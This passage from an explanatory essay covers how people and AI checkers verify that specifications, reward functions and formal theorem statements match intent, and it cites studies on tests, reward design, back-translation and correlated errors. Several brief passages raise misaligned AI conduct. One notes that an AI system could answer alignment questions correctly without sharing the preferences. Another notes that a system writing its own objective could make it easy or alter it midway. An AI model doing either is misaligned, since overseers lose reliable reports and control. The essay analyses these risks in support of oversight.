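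The common-elements specification had a completeness of only 0.6. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], it rejected [6] but accepted [4] and [5] as well as the right output, [4,5]. Another specification, for the greatest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For [2,5,9], it accepted the right answer, 7, but also accepted 8 and 1,000.

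A computer can't directly run many of these specifications, because a condition that begins "for every number" may cover infinitely many cases. The tool replaces the program with a line that returns the chosen output, then uses a verifier to try to prove that this output meets the specification. Verifiers sometimes fail to prove true statements, but the tool tries altered outputs only after the verifier has proved that the correct ones meet the specification. A failed proof therefore probably means that the specification rejects the altered output.

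*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a version that covers preconditions. It checks that if the input meets the precondition, the output is acceptable. When an input breaks the precondition, every output passes, right or wrong. The earlier search program had a faulty precondition that no number occurs twice. The list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] breaks this precondition, so the specification would accept every altered output for that list, which would expose the error. Tests without repeated numbers would not reveal it.

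The result is only as good as the tests and the alterations. Lahiri argues that altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, but the tool only drops an element from a list or inserts a random one. The tool would catch the earlier condition that accepted [1,1,3,4] only if the random number happened to repeat one already in the list. Some altered outputs are also acceptable, such as [5,4] in the common-elements example, so a good specification need not reject them all. The tests may also be wrong. One gave the cube of 5 as 25, apparently because someone had miscopied 125, and a correct specification failed it.

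*MutDafny* (2025) alters the program instead and checks whether the altered version still passes verification. This requires no tests, but it assumes the original program is correct, so it can't reveal a misreading that the program and the specification share.

### Asking where the programs disagree

In ordinary use, unlike on a benchmark, a person has to provide the right answers. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool that tries to ask the user informative questions. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests for one request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and prefers to ask about the tests that divide the programs most evenly. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is the smaller of *p* and *f* divided by the larger.

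Suppose a model has written ten programs for "remove duplicates". Six keep one copy of each number, and four remove every number that occurs more than once. All ten pass a test where [1,2,3] should give [1,2,3], so that test scores 0. Only the first six pass a test where [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,2,3,4], so that test scores 4/6, or 0.67. TiCoder would show the user the second test to confirm or reject. If the user confirms it, the tool discards the four programs that fail, and if the user rejects it, the tool discards the six that pass. The user can also reply that the program should never have to handle such an input.

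If every program misreads the request in the same way, a test that would expose the misreading scores 0, because all the programs give the same result on it. For the payment module, every candidate might charge again after a timeout, and TiCoder would then give a score of 0 to a test in which the first payment had already gone through. The programs may also differ on a case that doesn't matter. In one example, the top-ranked test concerned an empty list, on which 61 of 80 programs crashed. The request didn't cover empty lists, so the user's answer eliminated nothing.

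Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach on 15 programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine of them came from academia. In each of three short tasks, the programmers had to find the one correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct. For one task they had only the suggestions. For another they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and for the third they supplied the expected outputs themselves. In these two tasks, TiCoder used their answers to remove one or two of the programs.

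| | Suggestions only | Judge the tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not, and neither were the differences in time. Removing one or two suggestions would explain little of the improvement by itself, since it raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to at most 33%. The tests probably also helped people understand the task. Participants without tests struggled to phrase questions about the task until they had thought of an example.

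One task shows why judging an answer may be easier than supplying it. The program had to find the smallest whole number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. However, nobody judged a test that gave 3 as the answer. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might have accepted it, which is more likely given that the capture-the-flag players tended to approve what they saw. Participants did reject the wrong tests in another task, such as one that treated "Hello_world" as all lowercase, but that error is easier to see.

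If the user approves even one wrong test, TiCoder discards every correct program, and the user can then at best notice that none of the remaining programs is right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

They also simulated a user who never makes mistakes, using a reference program to supply the answers. On one benchmark, GPT-4's first choice of program was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. Most of the benefit came from the first question, which is encouraging for people with little time. But real users make mistakes, so these figures are an upper limit, and the problems were short exercises.

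### Training an agent and watching it

People usually judge a reward function by training an agent with it and seeing what the agent does. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, do this in a small simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

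Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. It would have been enough to give the agent 1 when it wasn't hungry and 0 when it was, but nearly all participants added something to help it learn. If an agent fully optimised the final reward functions, 83% of them led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when the corners were opposite.

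One expert gave a reward of −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is never to leave the water, even though the ranking of situations looks reasonable. An agent can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking forever. If it leaves for food nine steps away, it has only about a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty, and it gets −1 for each step it is thirsty on the way.

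Most of the experts (83%) rated situations one at a time, whereas a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. This suggests that people should judge whole sequences of behaviour rather than isolated moments.

Booth and colleagues also found that people overfitted their rewards to one training set-up. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Requiring a better result under only one algorithm is a generous definition of overfitting, but some of the gaps were very large. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger over a training run and submitted one that gave about 1,000 under the same algorithm.

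Booth and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a larger experiment without participants. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the results. When they changed the learning rate or how heavily the agent discounted later rewards, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order). Hungry-Thirsty is only one simple world, but an agent's behavior is evidence about the reward and the training set-up together, so an agent may behave badly even when its reward is good.

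### Comparing rankings of behaviour

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* avoids this problem because it requires no training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it to measure how far a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The person compares *trajectories*, which are complete records of what an agent did. The reward function ranks the same trajectories by their total reward, with later rewards discounted if the task requires it. The coefficient is

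σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

where *P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X* counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y* those tied only in the person's view. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that the two orders are exactly reversed.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six possible comparisons, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Correcting the order would take a crash penalty of more than 90. Few people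 could tell that a penalty of 50 was too small just by looking at it, but anyone can say whether they'd accept a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

The coefficient also stays the same under harmless changes, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Adding progress bonuses of the form γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each comparison have the same mix of starting points. This is an advantage over comparing a machine-written reward with one's own formula, since Eureka's better rewards often looked quite different from the human ones.

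In the first user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. An "expert" had ranked 12 trajectories, and participants had to pick the reward that better matched this ranking. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and the ranked trajectories, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they had a chart as well. Without the coefficient, more than half did no better than chance. Participants also reported a lower workload with the coefficient. They took about half as long with it, but this difference was not significant and excluded the time needed to produce the ranking.

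However, the researchers generated the expert's ranking from the number of steps without hunger, not from a person's judgements. They used the same number to measure how good an agent was, so participants could see from the coefficient how well each reward matched the standard by which the researchers would judge their choice. The study shows that people can use an accurate score, but it does not show that human judgements would produce one.

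*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this weakness in a study of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of landings and chose the better landing in each. The 11 participants, again practitioners, saw 15 of the pairs and then set eight weights in a reward function to match the researcher's preferences. All of them could see the total reward their weights gave each landing. Six also saw the coefficient, and the other five did not.

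The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. On average, agents landed on the pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% if not (*p* = 0.042). With so few people, one result can change the average a lot. The control group had five people and a standard error of also 20 percentage points, which suggests that one reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. Participants who saw the coefficient reported 30% less workload, but they still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't see it.

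People may not need to set the weights by hand. Muslimani and colleagues also had an algorithm fit the eight weights to the 148 judgements. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of participants who saw the coefficient. Agents trained with the simulator's standard reward landed there 100% of the time, so the judgements did not capture everything that mattered.

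It isn't clear how many judgements are enough. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 varied trajectories closely matched those based on 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a realistic racing game, the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents people would prefer only after they had judged more pairs than the paper's own system had collected. That system collected 10 judgements per round for at most four rounds.

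### What two answers can prove

A high coefficient suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reward and the person will agree on new cases. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask when a short test could prove this. They compare it to a driving test that a person who knows the right answers could give to any robot. If the objective is written down, anyone can get its answers without asking the robot, by running it on two cases and seeing which scores higher.

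Brown and colleagues start with a standard for passing. A robot's behaviour π is *ε-aligned* with a person whose reward function is *R* if, from every situation *s*,

*V**(*s*) − *V*^π(*s*) ≤ ε

Here *V**(*s*) is the highest total reward, by the person's own standard, that any behaviour could get from *s*, and *V*^π(*s*) is the total the robot's behaviour gets. If ε is 1, the robot's total may fall at most 1 below the highest possible, wherever it starts, and if ε is 0, it must equal that maximum.

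A robot can meet the strictest version without sharing the person's exact reward function. Brown and colleagues define the *aligned reward set* as all the reward functions under which every best behaviour is also best for the person. Sharing one best behaviour is not enough, because a reward that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good. The robot's best behaviours then include the person's favourite, but also the worst thing it could do.

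To see how a test can work, suppose the owner of a delivery robot scores each route as the number of steps plus 5 times the damage, where lower scores are better. The robot's objective has the same form, but its weight on damage, *w*, is unknown.

| Route | Steps | Damage | Owner's cost | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 + *w* |
| Short detour | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Long detour | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

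The owner asks the robot to choose between the direct route and the long detour. If it chooses the direct route, then 4 + *w* is less than 10, so *w* is below 6. The owner then asks it to choose between the direct route and the short detour. If it chooses the detour, then 7 is less than 4 + *w*, so *w* is above 3. Any weight between 3 and 6 puts the three routes in the owner's order, so these two answers are enough to check every choice in this small world, even if the owner never learns whether the weight is exactly 5.

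The test works even if the owner doesn't know how the robot weighs steps. If the robot minimizes *a* times the steps plus *b* times the damage, the two answers show that *b* is more than 3*a* and less than 6*a*. That is possible only if *a* is positive, so the robot must also prefer shorter routes.

The proof doesn't extend to a world with other routes. Suppose the short detour closes and an eight-step detour without damage opens. The owner gives this detour a penalty of 8 and the direct route a penalty of 9, so the owner prefers the detour. A robot with a damage weight of 3.5 passed the test, but it gives the direct route a penalty of only 7.5 and takes it. That choice is worse for the owner by 1, so the robot is no longer exactly aligned in the new world, although it still meets the standard for ε = 1.

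Brown and colleagues generalise the method to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Each comparison between a best action and a worse one puts a limit on the robot's weights, and a computer can discard the limits that follow from others. In one grid world, with a goal, ordinary ground and water to avoid, two comparisons between trajectories were enough to test any robot that met their assumptions. They prove that a person can establish exact alignment with any of four kinds of information about the robot:

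- the weights in its reward function
- the reward it assigns to enough different situations, at most one for each feature
- the total future reward it expects from situations and actions
- its preferences between trajectories

### Watching what a robot does

Observing actions alone isn't on the list. Suppose a robot chooses at random at a junction and goes the right way half the time. It will pass all ten of ten trials about once in 1,024 attempts. More trials make this less likely, but no finite number rules it out. The result is about certainty, so a person who can accept a small risk may still learn a lot by watching. In small random grid worlds, the best of three methods for choosing where to watch identified aligned robots with nearly perfect accuracy.

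If the person can design the test environments and see what the robot would do in every situation, two environments are enough. The result applies to all environments with the same situations and reward function, even if the available actions and their effects differ.

Brown and colleagues rescale the person's rewards so that the worst situation is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each of the other situations, the robot can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best situation or the worst. Suppose a situation is worth 0.6 to the person and the test allows an error of 0.05. In one environment, the gamble leads to the best situation with a probability of 0.55, so the robot should stay. In the other, the probability is 0.65, so the robot should gamble. If the robot does both, its own rescaled value for the situation must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. Together, the two environments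 test every situation this way at once.

Even with only two environments, the person would have to check about two million choices in a world with a million situations, and would need to know beforehand what each situation was worth to them. The proof also excludes a robot that is indifferent to everything, which could make all the right choices by luck. The theorem shows how much a tester gains by controlling the surroundings, but few principals could carry out the test.

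### What the proofs assume

The most serious assumption in the short tests is that the person and the robot use the same features. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot also dislikes noise, with a penalty of 2 for each noisy step. If the three routes in the test are all quiet, the owner learns nothing about noise from the robot's two answers. Later the robot finds a six-step route with no damage but three noisy steps. It gives the route a penalty of 6 and prefers it to the seven-step detour, but the owner's penalty for the route is 12. The owner could not discover this difference by asking more questions about steps and damage. The Lunar Lander study similarly assumed that its eight features were enough to describe a good landing.

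A weighted sum is less restrictive than it sounds, because a feature can be as complicated as necessary. If damage becomes much worse beyond some threshold, "damage above the threshold" can be another feature. Brown and colleagues also point to methods that let a robot detect when its features can't explain a person's feedback and ask for new ones. But the robot can detect a missing feature only if the feedback includes a case where that feature matters.

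The proofs also assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always does what its reward function ranks highest, and that it answers truthfully. A written scoring function meets these conditions because it gives the same case the same score every time. An AI system that answers questions about its preferences may not meet them. If it knew the right answers, it could give them even if they didn't match its preferences.

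A short test can prove more than a long list of judgements, but only if every human answer is right. If the owner mistakenly marks the long detour as the right answer to the first question, the test requires a damage weight above 6. It then fails a robot with the owner's own weight of 5 and passes one with a weight of 20. By contrast, one wrong comparison among the 66 possible pairs of 12 trajectories changes the coefficient by only about 0.03.

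There is little evidence from real people. Brown and colleagues built tests for a driving simulator from simulated human preferences, and the best ones were perfectly accurate, including one with only six questions. In a small pilot study using real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Fitting a reward to many judgements may be less sensitive to mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, errors don't change which reward fits best under their method if the person is more likely to be right than wrong about each pair.

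The cases must also resemble what the optimiser will find. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) considers it a strength that the coefficient covers all the trajectories, not only those that score highest. This can be a weakness when someone is about to optimise the objective. If a reward put the worst of 100 trajectories first but otherwise ranked them exactly as a person would, its coefficient would still be 0.96.

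People therefore need to judge some of the optimiser's best results, as the scientist did with SAGA's top ten molecules. But these results may be hard to judge. Fakhoury and colleagues mention a user who has to say whether a program has correctly found the 100th prime number. Most people can't tell without help whether it is 523 or 541.

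## Can other AI systems find the errors that people miss?

A second AI system could immediately give that user the correct 100th prime, 541. Checking a whole objective is harder, because the second system must work out what the objective requires and compare that with what someone wanted. Researchers have tried several methods, and each tends to miss particular kinds of error.

### Describing the objective without the request

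A model can be given both the request and the objective and asked whether they match, but Amster and colleagues argue that the request biases the answer. After the request "remove the front element", a model may read the specification as doing that and approve it even if it does something slightly different. Their tool, claimcheck, splits the work between two models. One translates the specification into plain English without access to the request, a step known as *back-translation*. The other, the judge, is given only this translation and the request, and compares them.

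The earlier specification that dropped the last element of a list instead of the first shows how this helps. It requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, where `a` is the input. Dafny counts positions from zero and leaves out the upper end of a range, so this range stops before the last element. The correct range, `a[1..]`, is also one element shorter than the input, so a reader who expects the right answer could easily accept the wrong one. The first model described the result as all the elements except the last, and the judge reported that the request was to remove the first.

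To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, each with a request and a formal text in one of four languages. People usually make such benchmarks by damaging some correct pairs, for instance by changing a number or negating a theorem, so a judge could score well just by noticing which texts look edited. This benchmark therefore includes 1,029 *controls*, which are edited texts that still mean the same thing. One control merges two separate conditions into one joined by "and". Controls make up more than half of the pairs whose text matches the request, so a judge that rejects every edited text scores badly.

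The score, *macro recall*, is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepted every pair would score 50. The hints in the table are a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches, which claimcheck's judge also receives.

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
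| The same, with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of claimcheck's improvement over the single model with hints came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the faulty statements and the single model rejected 95.9%, so claimcheck missed about 77 errors instead of 27. It still scored higher because it accepted about 107 more of the faithful statements. A principal who cares more about stopping bad objectives than about avoiding extra review would have done better on Lean with the single model with hints.

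Amster and colleagues also changed parts of the tool to see which ones mattered. When they gave the first model the request, the share of faulty pairs that the judge rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, as one would expect if the description had started to echo the request. The overall score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Giving the judge the formal text as well as the description lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, and removing the back-translation from that version lowered it by another 2.8 to 6.0.

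The main results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and back-translation helped less with a stronger judge. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it added 18.6 to 25.2 points to the score of a single model without hints. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91.4 to 94.8 without back-translation or hints, and claimcheck came within a point of Gemini's score with hints. But these comparisons used the version in which the judge also sees the formal text, which did worse with Sonnet. The version that hides the formal text might still help a strong judge.

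Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones. Most of the faulty theorems in Isabelle and Rocq simply state the opposite of the original. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by the Mathesis project, which used Lean statements written by models and labelled by people. In that comparison, back-translation scored 0.65 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, while showing one model both texts scored 0.85. Mathesis used an older model throughout, so the two results may not conflict, but they leave some doubt about how well claimcheck would handle models' real mistakes.

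### Auditing work that experts had already checked

The audits of the 50 *Annals* theorem statements are better evidence that AI systems can find errors people miss, because Browning and colleagues had already reviewed each statement themselves. They ran three AI audits on every file, first with Claude Fable 5, then with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and then with Fable 5 again. They gave the models the paper and the Lean file, asked them to look for subtle errors, including in the definitions, and suggested testing special cases. People reviewed everything the models reported.

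The audits found nothing significant beyond the 11 faulty statements and the seven papers with missing assumptions. The human reviewers knew Lean, had expertise across a range of fields, and were looking for this kind of mistake, so they probably didn't miss errors through lack of skill or attention. Experts may overlook some cases because nobody in their field has a reason to consider them. For example, one of the published theorems allows polynomials with no variables and is false for some of them. A model can try many such cases with little compute.

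The result doesn't show that AI systems review better than experts, because the audits came last and the models could find only errors that people had missed. Browning and colleagues don't report how many errors their own review had already removed, and nobody tested whether the models would have caught those. They also don't report how many false alarms the models raised or which audit found which error, which would help to estimate how many errors remain. If two independent audits find mostly the same errors, there are probably few left, and less overlap suggests there are more.

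Nobody has found another mistake since the release. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs show that all 40 are true, which rules out many possible errors, but some could be weaker than the published theorems. The other ten statements had no proof.

AI audits can also produce many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to dismiss about three false warnings for each real one. It was better at noticing missing content than content that the formal version misrepresented. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms, but the *Annals* audit gives no comparable figure.

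### Trying to solve the problem

A prover can test a formal statement without access to the request. If mathematicians have failed for decades to settle a conjecture, and a prover refutes the formal version in a few lines, the formal version probably misstates the conjecture. A very short proof is suspicious for the same reason.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a simple proving system on 236 statements that the Formal Conjectures collection listed as open. It settled eight of them and found several faulty statements by producing short disproofs. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces, whose Lean statement left out the *Hausdorff* condition. This condition requires any two different points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Mathematicians usually take it for granted, but without it some strange spaces make the statement false.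 Moalla and colleagues also list a problem about the smallest triangle formed by three distinct points. The Lean version allowed the same point to be used twice, which gives a triangle with no area.

Disproofs can also be useful during ordinary work. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a plasma physics project that made 220 submissions to the prover Aristotle. It proved 111, typically in about 9 minutes, and disproved 28, typically in about half an hour. Some disproofs revealed missing assumptions, and the paper calls them arguably more valuable than the proofs. The other 81 submissions produced neither a proof nor a disproof, and those that came back unfinished had typically run for more than five hours.

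A proof can also reveal that the original question was ambiguous. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős problems. Two of these concerned the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. The share among the first *N* numbers may keep rising and falling as *N* grows, so "density" could mean the level it settles at, if any, or its upper or lower limit. The Lean versions used the first meaning. After the system found proofs, one problem was reworded to say "lower density" and the other "upper density". The system then solved the corrected versions too.

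*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variation for problems with a single right answer. A prover tries several answers, and if it can prove two different ones, the formal statement must be wrong. One problem was to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formal version required only a number that divides 12, so the prover could prove both 3 and 6. The method flagged at least 6.1% of the statements written by three open models, and 1.8% of those written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

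Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this method catches only some errors. If the formal version had given each child 6 candies, the only provable answer would have been 2, and the statement would have passed.

All these tests work only if the faulty statement is easy to prove or disprove. When it is as hard as the intended one, the prover is likely to fail on both. Half of the unfaithful statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit were of this kind. A prover can also fail to disprove a false statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof produced no disproofs in ten runs on the same 100 statements, even though four of them were unprovable as written.

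Stronger provers should expose more errors, but they will also prove more difficult statements that don't match what people meant, with long proofs that look normal. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had experts check the meaning of every Erdős statement their system solved. They added a less laborious safeguard for 492 conjectures about number sequences, which Gemini had translated into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few known terms of the sequence. A definition that started the sequence in the wrong place would normally fail this test.

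The same idea works for software. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, which tries to write a trivial program that satisfies a specification. A similar test for a scoring function would search for worthless results with high scores. But someone would have to recognise that those results are worthless, whereas Lean can confirm a disproof by itself.

### Asking questions about a specification

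When a company replaces an old computer system, it often wants the new one to follow the same business rules, so the old code can serve as a record of what the company wants. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) use such code to check written requirements.

A *probe* is a question about what the program does, together with an answer taken from the code. In one example, the question is what discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, and the code's answer is 15%. A model answers the question from the requirements alone, and a second model call compares the two answers. If the requirements give a 20% discount, they contradict the code. If they don't mention the discount, they have a gap. A model then revises the requirements to fix these faults, and the process repeats with new questions.

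Erata and colleagues tried this on 15 programs from a credit-card application. Over seven revisions, the share of correct answers to 911 separate test questions rose from 58.7% to 88.5%. It reached 81.7% when a model revised the requirements by reading the code without probes.

The revisions also introduced errors. Suppose each revision fixes a fraction π of the wrong answers and makes a fraction *r* of the right ones wrong. The share of right answers then stops rising at π/(π + *r*). In the last revision of 13 of the programs, π was 0.373 and *r* was 0.029, so the limit was about 93%. The share had already reached that level, and the revision lowered it slightly.

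An expert compared a sample of the work with the original code:

- Of 120 answers taken from the code, 119 were right.
- The models' verdicts were right for 93 of 120 probes on the original requirements and 109 of 120 on the final ones.
- Of 30 edits, 25 were right and five introduced a false claim. Four of those five also added something correct.

About one edit in six created a new error, although with only 30 edits the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. A system that correctly finds a gap may still fill it with something false, so a person needs to check both the reported gap and the fix. The expert started from judgements drafted by an AI system, which may have made agreement with the models more likely, but overruled 25 of the 120 drafts about the original requirements.

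In another check that avoided this problem, professional analysts who had no contact with the project reviewed the requirements for a different system. Failed probes flagged 77% of the requirements that the analysts considered faulty, but also 45% of the rest. Some of that 45% may have been real errors that the analysts missed, so it isn't a false alarm rate, but it does suggest that someone would have a lot of warnings to sort through.

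### What is left for people

People still have to settle disputes, including some about what the principal wants. In a later test, Erata and colleagues asked five specialists to judge 24 faults that the probes had reported. The specialists confirmed 15 by majority, rejected seven and tied on two. Of the 35 votes on faults in data and business rules, 34 were to confirm. Votes on faults in screens and navigation split 24 to 24, because the specialists disagreed about how much of the old interface the new system should keep. Whoever is responsible for the new system has to decide that, because reading the code more carefully can't settle it.

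People also have to supply intent that the request leaves out. A specification to "retry the payment after a timeout" would pass back-translation because it matches what the user asked for. A similar gap appeared when Tsoukalas and colleagues worked on a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. AlphaProof Nexus solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued ones. The researchers found a likely counterexample to the intended version by numerical search, and the system proved that it worked.

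Finally, to decide when to trust a checker, people need to know how often it agrees with careful human judgement. An automated judge can approve far too many statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that one such judge approved about 97% of the statements written by a translation system called Herald and about 98% of those from another system, Kimina. People accepted only 63% to 70% of Herald's statements but 88% to 91% of Kimina's, a difference that the judge's approval rates barely showed.

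A checker that performs well on one set of errors may not perform as well on another. Suppose 20 of 100 objectives are wrong, and a checker performs as claimcheck did on Lean. It approves about 72 objectives, of which about two are wrong. If the real errors are subtler than the planted ones and the checker catches only half of them, it approves about 80 objectives, of which about ten are wrong. The principal sees a similar number of approvals in both cases.

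Some projects require several checks to agree. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) counts a theorem as verified only if it passes a direct comparison, a back-translation check, and tests for numerical errors and vacuity. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) requires two AI judges to give a translation at least 9 out of 10. Requiring agreement catches more errors if the checks have different weaknesses, but it helps much less if they share a misreading with the system that wrote the objective. It also rejects more good objectives.

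A principal can test a checker by having people carefully review a random sample of the objectives it has approved. If they find no errors in 60, the true error rate among approvals is probably below 5%. That estimate assumes the reviewers would have noticed any errors.

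## What changes when the system that writes the objective also pursues it?

Aristotle proved a human-written formal version of Erdős problem 124, while AxiomProver wrote its own formal version of Fel's conjecture and then proved it. Either arrangement can end in a valid proof of the wrong statement. But if one party writes the statement and another tries to prove it, the second may notice something odd that the first overlooked. A system that does both may repeat its own misreading. It also benefits if the objective is easy to meet, and it can change the objective partway through.

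An objective can be reviewed with more or less separation from the model that wrote it. The reviewer can be the same model in the same conversation, a fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier reasoning, a model from another company, or a person. How much the review helps depends largely on whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the objective.

### When two checks miss the same errors

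Suppose one check misses 30% of faulty objectives and another misses 20%. If their failures are independent, the second check misses 20% of the faulty objectives that the first missed, so 6% get past both. But those that the first check missed may be unusually hard to detect, and the second may miss far more than 20% of them.

| How the failures are related | Faulty objectives that pass both checks, out of 100 |
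|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 |
| They are independent | 6 |
| The second check misses half of what the first missed | 15 |
| They coincide as far as possible | 20 |

In the bottom row, the first check misses everything the second one misses, so the principal would do just as well with the second check alone.

The classic test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it, and ran every version on a million test inputs.

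All but four of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times. One pair of programs, from different universities, shows how strong the link could be. One failed on 97 inputs and the other on 2,297, and they shared 94 failures, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance.

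About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle at one of them, but covered only one of the two possible values, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also raise the possibility that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones, in which case more testing of the same kind would make the remaining errors more alike.

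In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many pairs of programs from different agents, or in different languages, failed on exactly the same inputs.

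Most of the failing programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and mistakenly calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), that circle has a radius of about 5, although a circle of radius 1 can contain them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this one looks like a simple geometry error.

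Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The single-program average is a little misleading, because one program failed 10,469 times and the rest average about 173. A group of three could outvote that program, but not a mistake that two of its members shared. About 32% of the groups still failed, on roughly 416 inputs each.

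These experiments used programs written from a detailed specification, whereas a formulator usually starts from a much vaguer request. Vagueness could make misreadings more varied, or lead formulators to the same obvious but wrong reading. The evidence that language models share wrong answers in general is better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choices. If two formulators that had both misread a request behaved like this, comparing their objectives would expose the problem only 40% of the time.

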